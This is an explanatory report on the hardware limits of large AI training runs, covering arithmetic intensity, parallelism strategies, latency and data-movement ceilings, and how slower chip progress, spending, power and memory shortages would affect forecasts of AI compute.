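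The same test gives a rule for training. When a chip multiplies a large weight matrix by a small batch of tokens, the intensity is about equal to the number of tokens. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that a GPU needs to process about 300 tokens at a time to pass the test. Training batches contain millions of tokens.

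Some parts of a model, such as the functions that layers apply to each number separately, do few operations per byte. The standard way of computing attention, in which the model relates each token to the others, also moves a lot of data. The program FlashAttention reduces these transfers and tripled the training speed of GPT-2, though Constantin thought this was an unusually favorable case. Google's guide *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* recommends similar software for its newest chips.

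Memory limits speed when a model generates text for one user, because the chips use each weight only once before they have to read it again for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* works through an example with GLM-5, an open-weight model, on a server with eight B200s. The server can read 64 trillion bytes per second, and the model needs about 21 billion bytes per token, so one user can get at most about 3,050 tokens per second. At that rate the GPUs do less than 2 percent of the arithmetic they can do, even by their 16-bit rating.

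Serving many users at once makes better use of the chips, because each weight read from memory is used for all of them. It doesn't help with the KV cache, the store of intermediate results, because each user has a separate one. How To Scale Your Model includes a similar exercise, in which each example in a batch needs its own matrix. With 8-bit numbers, the intensity (operations per byte moved) stays at about 2 however large the batch is.

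### How developers split a run

A training step takes one batch of tokens, calculates how to adjust the weights and applies the adjustments. Developers can split this work across chips in several ways.

- **By data.** Each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add up the adjustments they calculated for each weight.
- **By layer.** One group holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. Each group passes its results for every token to the next.
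- **Within a layer.** Each chip holds part of every weight matrix and calculates partial sums. The chips must combine these sums in each layer before they can continue.
- **By expert.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Chips hold different experts and send tokens to each other.

The amount of traffic differs greatly. The table applies formulas from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights in 96 layers, trained on hypothetical batches of 4 million tokens.

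| Way of splitting | When chips communicate | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|
| By data | Once per step | 350 billion for each extra copy |
| By layer | Whenever tokens pass to the next group | 100 billion for each extra group |
| Within a layer | In every layer, forward and backward | 19 trillion for each extra slice |

Splitting by layer needs the least communication, but later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into pieces that follow each other through the layers. With p groups and m pieces, the share of time a chip spends idle is

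idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 groups, chips are idle 94 percent of the time if the batch stays whole, 48 percent if it is split into 16 pieces and 10 percent if it is split into 128. With 31 pieces, a newer schedule can remove nearly all the idle time by postponing some of the backward calculations to fill the gaps. But splitting the batch into more pieces makes the matrices smaller, which lowers the arithmetic intensity.

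Developers combine these methods and put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Splits within a layer usually stay inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs. Splits by layer and by data run across servers over slower networks, as *LLM training* describes. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes how two large training runs combined the methods. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links.

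| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| Split within a layer | 8 ways | none |
| Split by expert | none | 64 ways |
| Split by layer | 16 ways | 16 ways |
| Split by data | 128 ways | 2 ways |
| Tokens per batch | 16 million | 62.9 million |

The test for memory also applies to the links between chips, counting bytes sent instead of bytes read. It is getting harder to pass because chips are improving faster than their links. Google's TPU v5p needs about 2,550 operations for each byte it sends, and the later Trillium needs 5,100 in some arrangements, according to MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations* gives about 11,500 for Ironwood, Trillium's successor, and warns that chips may wait for data if developers split individual layers across them.

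Nvidia has the same problem between servers. *GPUs for LLMs* calculates that the B200 does 2.25 times as much arithmetic as the H100, while the links between eight-GPU servers are no faster. When developers split the work only by data, each B200 therefore needs 5,625 tokens per step to stay busy, compared with 2,475 for each H100.

### Why the steps have to run in order

More chips can speed up each training step, but every step uses the weights from the one before. A developer can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, up to a point. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights. More tokens average out the noise, but once the estimate is good, further tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

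progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

Suppose the critical batch size is 10 million tokens. With a batch of 1 million tokens, each step makes 9 percent of the maximum possible progress. With 10 million it makes 50 percent, with 100 million 91 percent, and with 1 billion 99 percent. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens makes each step 5.5 times as useful, while going from 100 million to 1 billion makes it only 1.09 times as useful, though both increases use ten times the compute per step.

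Each step also has a minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long Nvidia's A100 takes to multiply matrices of different sizes and found that even tiny ones take about 4.5 microseconds, mostly because of the overhead of starting and finishing the program. Sending results to other chips takes a few microseconds more, so they assumed 9 microseconds per multiplication. This leads to a ceiling on training compute:

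- A model with 100 layers does two multiplications per layer going forward and two going backward. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months is enough time for about 2.2 billion such steps.
- At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that models make the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per weight, so the model should have 440 trillion weights.
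- Six operations per weight and token then give about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Adding more chips cannot overcome this limit, which is a case of Amdahl's law. More FLOP/s per chip would not help either, because the time is spent on delays rather than arithmetic, so only chips and links that respond faster would reduce it.

Current training runs take far longer per step than this minimum. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 72 days, which works out to 6.6 seconds per step. That is more than 1,000 times the minimum for a model with 100 layers.

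Epoch AI made a similar estimate of this latency limit in 2024, with different assumptions.

| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 60 million, rising with model size |
| Minimum time per layer and step | 36 microseconds | 290–440 microseconds |
| Ceiling, in operations | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI assumed slower communication, since combining results across many servers takes several stages, but its longer runs and larger batches roughly offset this. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and both used the same measurement of the A100.

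### The lower ceiling, from moving data

Chips start to waste time well before a run reaches the latency limit. A developer who wants 100 times as much compute in the same three months needs 100 times as many chips. Under the 20-token rule, the model has only 10 times as many weights, and the critical batch size grows even more slowly. Each chip therefore gets a smaller piece of each multiplication and must move more bytes per operation.

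Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this with a program that searched for the fastest way to split each run. They defined the ceiling as the size at which utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives the results for three-month runs of models without experts. In the first four rows, the GPUs are in servers of eight.

| Hardware | Ceiling, in operations |
|---|---|
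| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with one-tenth of the delays | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The H100 has a lower ceiling than the A100, even though it is three times as fast. A faster chip finishes its piece of work sooner, so it needs a larger piece to stay busy while data is in transit, and the run can't be divided among as many chips. When the weights don't fit in on-chip memory, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified equations imply that the ceiling is proportional to

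(link bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (chip speed)⁴

where each quantity is the total for one server. Doubling chip speed without improving anything else would lower the ceiling 16-fold. Slower progress in FLOP/s would therefore make it easier to combine many chips, if links and memory kept improving.

A run can go past this ceiling, but utilization then falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips therefore do only about five times as much work.

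### How close the largest runs are

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The run used Blackwell GPUs in groups of 72, and Nvidia's chief executive said there were plans to bring 400,000 online next. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 of these GPUs would take about 109 days to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

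The H100's ceiling of 2 × 10²⁸ is 21 times Astra's compute. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that ceiling in about two years and the latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ in about six.

Blackwell reduces the lower ceiling for servers of eight GPUs and raises it for groups of 72. With Blackwell's speed and memory bandwidth, and 50 billion bytes per second per GPU between groups, the simplified equations give a ceiling of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations for servers of eight, about three times Astra's compute. For groups of 72, they give about 2 × 10²⁹, more than 200 times Astra's. The larger group raises the ceiling 81-fold because it has nine times the speed, link bandwidth and memory bandwidth of the smaller one. This calculation treats each group as a single large chip and ignores delays inside it, so 2 × 10²⁹ is probably too high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also warn that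 their figures could be off by a factor of 10 to 100, and they ignored broken GPUs, which become common in very large clusters.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Astra used at least four times as many GPUs, each about eight times as fast. OpenAI would have needed about 800,000 A100s to train Astra in the same time at the same utilization. Communication between GPUs would probably not have prevented this, because the simulated ceiling for A100s is about 30 times Astra's compute. Cost, electricity and the supply of chips would have been harder problems.

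### What would raise the ceilings

In the simulations, either faster links or shorter delays alone raise the H100's ceiling by a factor of 5 to 20, while both together raise it 2,500-fold. Engineers can shorten delays by connecting servers more directly or by improving the software that passes messages. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote its own version of Nvidia's communication software and said this saved tens of microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think present technology can cut delays by at most about tenfold, which would raise the latency limit 100-fold.

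Distant data centers can share a training run because groups that split the run by data communicate only once per step. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber linking data centers across the United States. Each synchronization would take 110 milliseconds, allowing 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60-million-token batches, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Bandwidth is a tighter limit, and a single 2024 network switch would restrict the run to 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers can add switches and fibers, and Epoch AI expected the links available by 2030 to support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ operations.

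Changing the models could help more than changing the hardware. Both ceilings grow with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so a model with half as many layers, each wider, could use four times as much compute. Researchers don't know how much performance such a model would lose. Experiments have removed up to half of the middle layers of trained models with little loss, but this result might not hold for models trained without those layers from the start.

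The critical batch size is the most important unknown. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported growth close to the cube root, which would raise the data-movement ceiling in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³.

Later experiments suggest something in between. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an experiment on a small model in which the critical batch size grew with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. It found that model size makes little difference when the number of tokens is fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also describes evidence that most of the growth comes from training on more tokens. If tokens grow with the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla study, the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of about 0.24. The equations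 then give a data-movement ceiling of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations for H100s in servers of eight, and a latency limit of about 2 × 10³³. These results come from models with at most a few billion weights, so they may not hold for the largest ones.

Developers can also change the batch size during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical size throughout the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off. The researchers retrained the smaller model, increasing the batch size as the critical size grew, and got slightly better results in 43 percent fewer steps.

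### Reinforcement learning

The simulations describe pre-training, but developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning for that model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many chips. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts on their own, communicating only to return results and receive new weights. In an extreme case, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train the network. If a large share of Astra's compute went into generating attempts, the part of the run that needed fast links used fewer than 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it further below the ceilings.

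However, the model has to write each attempt one token at a time. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 1 million tokens takes 2.8 hours. If every round of adjustments had to wait for attempts of that length, a 90-day run would have time for fewer than 800 rounds. More chips would allow more attempts per round but not more rounds. Developers can adjust the model before the slowest attempts finish, but it then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. To finish each attempt sooner, they need chips that generate each token faster, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth and short delays.

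## What slower chip progress would do to forecasts of AI compute

Slower chip progress would have little effect on AI compute while developers keep multiplying their spending, but a large effect once they stop. At current rates, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about a year and a half. If a dollar stopped buying more computing each year, tenfold growth would take about five months longer. If spending grew only 10 percent a year, it would take about five years with chip progress and 24 years without it.

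### Four combinations of spending and chip progress

The compute a developer can afford depends on how much it spends and how much computing each dollar buys, so

yearly growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

years to grow tenfold = ln 10 / ln (yearly growth)

The cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table assumes that price-performance improves 40 percent a year, between the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured since 2023 and the roughly 30 percent of the longer record. Multiplying the two gives 4.9-fold growth in compute a year, close to the fivefold growth in Epoch AI's data on training runs. The slow case assumes that spending grows 10 percent a year.

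| Case | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips keep their pace | 4.9-fold | 1.4 | 2,800-fold |
| Spending keeps its pace, price-performance stops improving | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 530-fold |
| Spending slows, chips keep their pace | 1.54-fold | 5.3 | 8.7-fold |
| Both slow | 1.1-fold | 24 | 1.6-fold |

Five years of chip progress multiply compute by 5.4, regardless of how fast spending grows. On a logarithmic scale, that is 21 percent of the total growth in compute in the first case, where spending grows quickly, and 78 percent in the third, where it grows slowly.

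In the third case, compute takes 4.7 years to grow tenfold if price-performance improves 49 percent a year, and 6.4 years if it improves 30 percent. Spending might slow less than the table assumes. If it grew 25 percent a year, compute would take about four years to grow tenfold if chips kept improving and about ten if they did not.

Compute growth could slow before growth in hardware spending does. Part of the 3.5-fold rise in costs comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to stop lengthening around 2027. This lengthening has contributed about 1.5-fold a year. Without it, compute would grow only about 3.2-fold a year, a bigger slowdown than losing chip progress would cause.

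### Why the next 2,000-fold increase could take until 2050

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, made the best-known argument for such a slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He tracked the largest training systems rather than the largest training runs, so his growth rates exclude any increase in compute from training for longer.

| Year | System | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
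| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | not given | $770 billion |

Computing power grows 3.55-fold a year in this series, or about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Nesov considered a $140 billion system "borderline plausible" but thought nobody would pay for the $770 billion one unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending levels off in 2028, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050.

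He also expected the second increase to improve models less than the first, because developers will have run out of text written by people. He estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained on the 2028 system could use 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion would have to train on each one 14 times, and experiments suggest that repetition becomes much less useful after about five times.

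The hardware has arrived roughly on Nesov's schedule. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Developers have been slower to use that much computing power to train one model. Nesov calculated that a 2026 system could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Plans for 2028 also look smaller than he projected. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, a quarter of the computing power of Nesov's $140 billion system.

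### Whether revenue can sustain the spending

Nesov's forecast depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success, and revenue has since grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that level of revenue, a $140 billion system that lasts several years now looks affordable.

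The economy sets a tighter limit. Large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this still would not meet demand. Epoch AI puts total AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and says it already takes up most of the cloud companies' operating profits.

Leading developers can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip supply.

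Slower chip progress would greatly increase the investment needed to keep AI compute growing at the same rate. To increase the supply of compute fourfold a year, investment has to rise 2.9-fold a year if price-performance improves 40 percent annually, and fourfold if it doesn't improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach about $8 trillion in 2029 in the first case and $16 trillion in the second. Epoch AI thinks even the smaller increase is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

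You and Bye are unsure how long revenue can keep growing at its current pace. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, and the resulting surge in revenue could fade, as the surge from ChatGPT did after 2023. If revenue instead kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Revenue growth has therefore probably delayed the slowdown in spending, but it can prevent one altogether only if AI transforms the economy. Compute would keep growing for at least some years even if spending stopped rising, because a company with a flat budget can add chips faster than its old ones wear out.

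### Whether chip progress itself depends on spending

Nesov assumed that chips would keep improving at the same rate as spending leveled off. A commenter on his essay objected that better chips require ever more researchers and money. If chip sales stopped growing, the research they fund would stop growing too, and the commenter thought progress might then fall to almost nothing. Nesov replied that he meant the rate of 1.4-fold a year as a reference point and was not confident in it. He agreed that a stall in price-performance would make the slowdown worse, but thought spending would probably keep rising somewhat as more people adopted AI.

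*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* raises a similar objection, arguing that the rising cost of chip factories cannot outgrow the economy forever. If computing had become cheaper only because manufacturers kept building more expensive factories, holding factory spending to a constant share of the economy would make price-performance double about every 20 years instead of every three and a half.

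A toy calculation suggests that progress would slow gradually instead of stopping. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had to grow about 7 percent a year to keep transistor density doubling on schedule. Suppose that price-performance follows the same pattern and that each doubling takes proportionally more effort than the last. If effort then stays flat, the growth rate after t years is

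initial growth rate / (1 + 0.07 × t)

Growth would fall from 40 percent a year to about 18 percent after 14 years, and Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase would take 55 years instead of 22. The calculation is crude because much of the past gain in price-performance came from chip design and shorter number formats, which may not follow this pattern. But it supports the reader's main point that Nesov's 2050 date is too early if research budgets level off along with spending on chips.

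Another reader estimated growth from the supply side, multiplying the area of silicon that factories produce by its performance per square millimeter. If production grew 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached about the same figure by assuming that spending would grow 10 percent a year, the third case in the table above, and moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase to around 2045.

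In a discussion of Nvidia's profit margins, Nesov calculated that cutting the price of an H100 server by 90 percent would make a training system 62 percent cheaper. This could happen only once, and at 1.4-fold annual growth it would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Competition may already be reducing Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

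### Cotra's price forecast from 2020

Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" was the most influential attempt to base an AI forecast on the price of computing. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and fall about a million-fold in total.

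Cotra's model projected that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The projection was close partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Grok 4's 246 million GPU-hours cost roughly $320 million, using Nesov's full cost of $45,000 per H100, including the building and network, and an assumed life of four years. A dollar therefore bought about four times as many operations as Cotra expected, and xAI spent about a third as much.

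Cotra's forecast that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years has also held up well. That rate means price-performance grows 32 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found doubling times from 2.07 years for GPUs used in AI research to 2.95 years for the top GPUs, and progress has been faster since 2023. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had called the forecast too optimistic. That criticism was wrong about the first few years, but it covered 50 years and could still turn out to be right.

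A million-fold fall in the cost of computing looks out of reach for conventional chips. Buying an H100 and running it for five years costs $33,000, of which about $3,000 is electricity. Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency can improve at most about 200-fold. At the same electricity price, the same work would then still need about $15 of electricity, so computing would become at most about 2,200 times cheaper even if the chips were free.

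Cotra's forecast for the arrival of transformative AI, centered on the 2050s, has fared worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Cotra got the price of chips about right but underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the forecast could be decades off.

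### Electric power

Chip progress also reduces the power that a given amount of computing needs. In 2024 Epoch AI projected a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B took. Meta's cluster for that model needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected the new run to need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts, because of three changes:

- chips that do four times as many operations per joule, after improving 1.28-fold a year
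- 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which double efficiency
- training runs three times as long

If chips did not become more efficient, the same run would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a single site would have at most 2 to 5 gigawatts, and that a leading company could use about 8 gigawatts by linking several sites. The run would therefore be possible with efficiency gains but probably not without them. Efficiency matters here even while spending is growing fast, because a developer that can afford the chips may still be unable to get the electricity.

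Newer figures suggest that power will be scarce. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency sees power supply barely keeping up with AI. The 93 largest planned sites would together have about 50 gigawatts. OpenAI alone expects to use more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

This projection implies much slower growth in AI computing than recent chip sales do. If AI's power use doubles in four years and efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, AI computing grows 5.4-fold. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales have, it grows 39-fold over the same period. The difference may arise because the agency's projection already assumes that spending levels off. The headline figure of $4 trillion in spending, spread over four years, would be $1 trillion a year, which is about the current level.

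EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) cites a forecast by the property company JLL that total data center capacity will grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. Companies could shift more of that power from other uses to AI, but they would still need much more efficient chips to increase AI compute 39-fold.

### Lead times and memory

Larger investments also take longer to pay off, which could slow growth even if investors have the money. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of spending:

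| Total investment in compute | What takes the time | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

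Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for returns. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. Epoch AI calculated that, with these longer waits, a developer on course to own $1 trillion of compute around 2030 would reach that level around 2035 instead.

The predicted slowdown has not yet shown up in spending. Epoch AI based its estimate on OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, but it later put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Developers can now build a gigawatt data center in about 2.1 years, at the short end of the range in the table. Most of the longest delay, the wait for new chip factories, is still to come.

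Better chips reduce how much a company has to build to reach a given amount of compute. A company that wants ten times as much compute in four years has to spend 2.6 times as much if price-performance improves 40 percent a year, and ten times as much if it stays flat.

High-bandwidth memory and packaging were already scarce in 2024, and high-bandwidth memory is now the main limit on AI chip production. Fast-growing demand makes the shortage worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in 2026, so a dollar bought less rented computing even though new chips were better.

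Denser logic transistors do little to relieve a memory shortage. If memory prices doubled, a B200 would cost about 45 percent more to make. For a company that buys its chips near cost, that increase would cancel about a year of progress in price-performance. Memory makers can eventually build more factories, so the shortage is more likely to delay growth than to limit it permanently.

### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

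*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. It projects that training compute itself will grow only 2.5-fold a year over the next decade because of power and other limits. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, slower growth in compute matters much less. Even if training compute grew only 10 percent a year, effective compute, which also counts gains from algorithms, would grow 3.3-fold.

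But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by treating compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The table applies both assumptions to the four cases.

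| Case | Years for effective compute to grow tenfold, algorithms improve threefold a year | Same, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips keep their pace | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Price-performance stops improving | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Spending slows | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Both slow | 1.9 | 14 |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the "time horizon" of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They used OpenAI's plans, in which spending on compute slows after about 2028, and assumed that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, agents reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If agents must complete the tasks 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

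The evidence for the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the link between compute and ability, but not the assumption that algorithms depend only on compute. The model also rules out AI systems doing enough of the research to speed it up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that, once AI can replace human AI researchers, each improvement will lead to a larger one without any more hardware.

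AI could also speed up chip progress. It would probably help most with design, where engineers can test ideas in simulation, and least with manufacturing, where they have to build machines and process wafers to find out what works. The largest past gains from design, such as tensor cores, reached customers without a new factory. An AI system that found another improvement of that size could make up for several years of slow transistor progress. To speed up transistor progress, it would also have to shorten the time manufacturers take to develop a process and build a factory for it.
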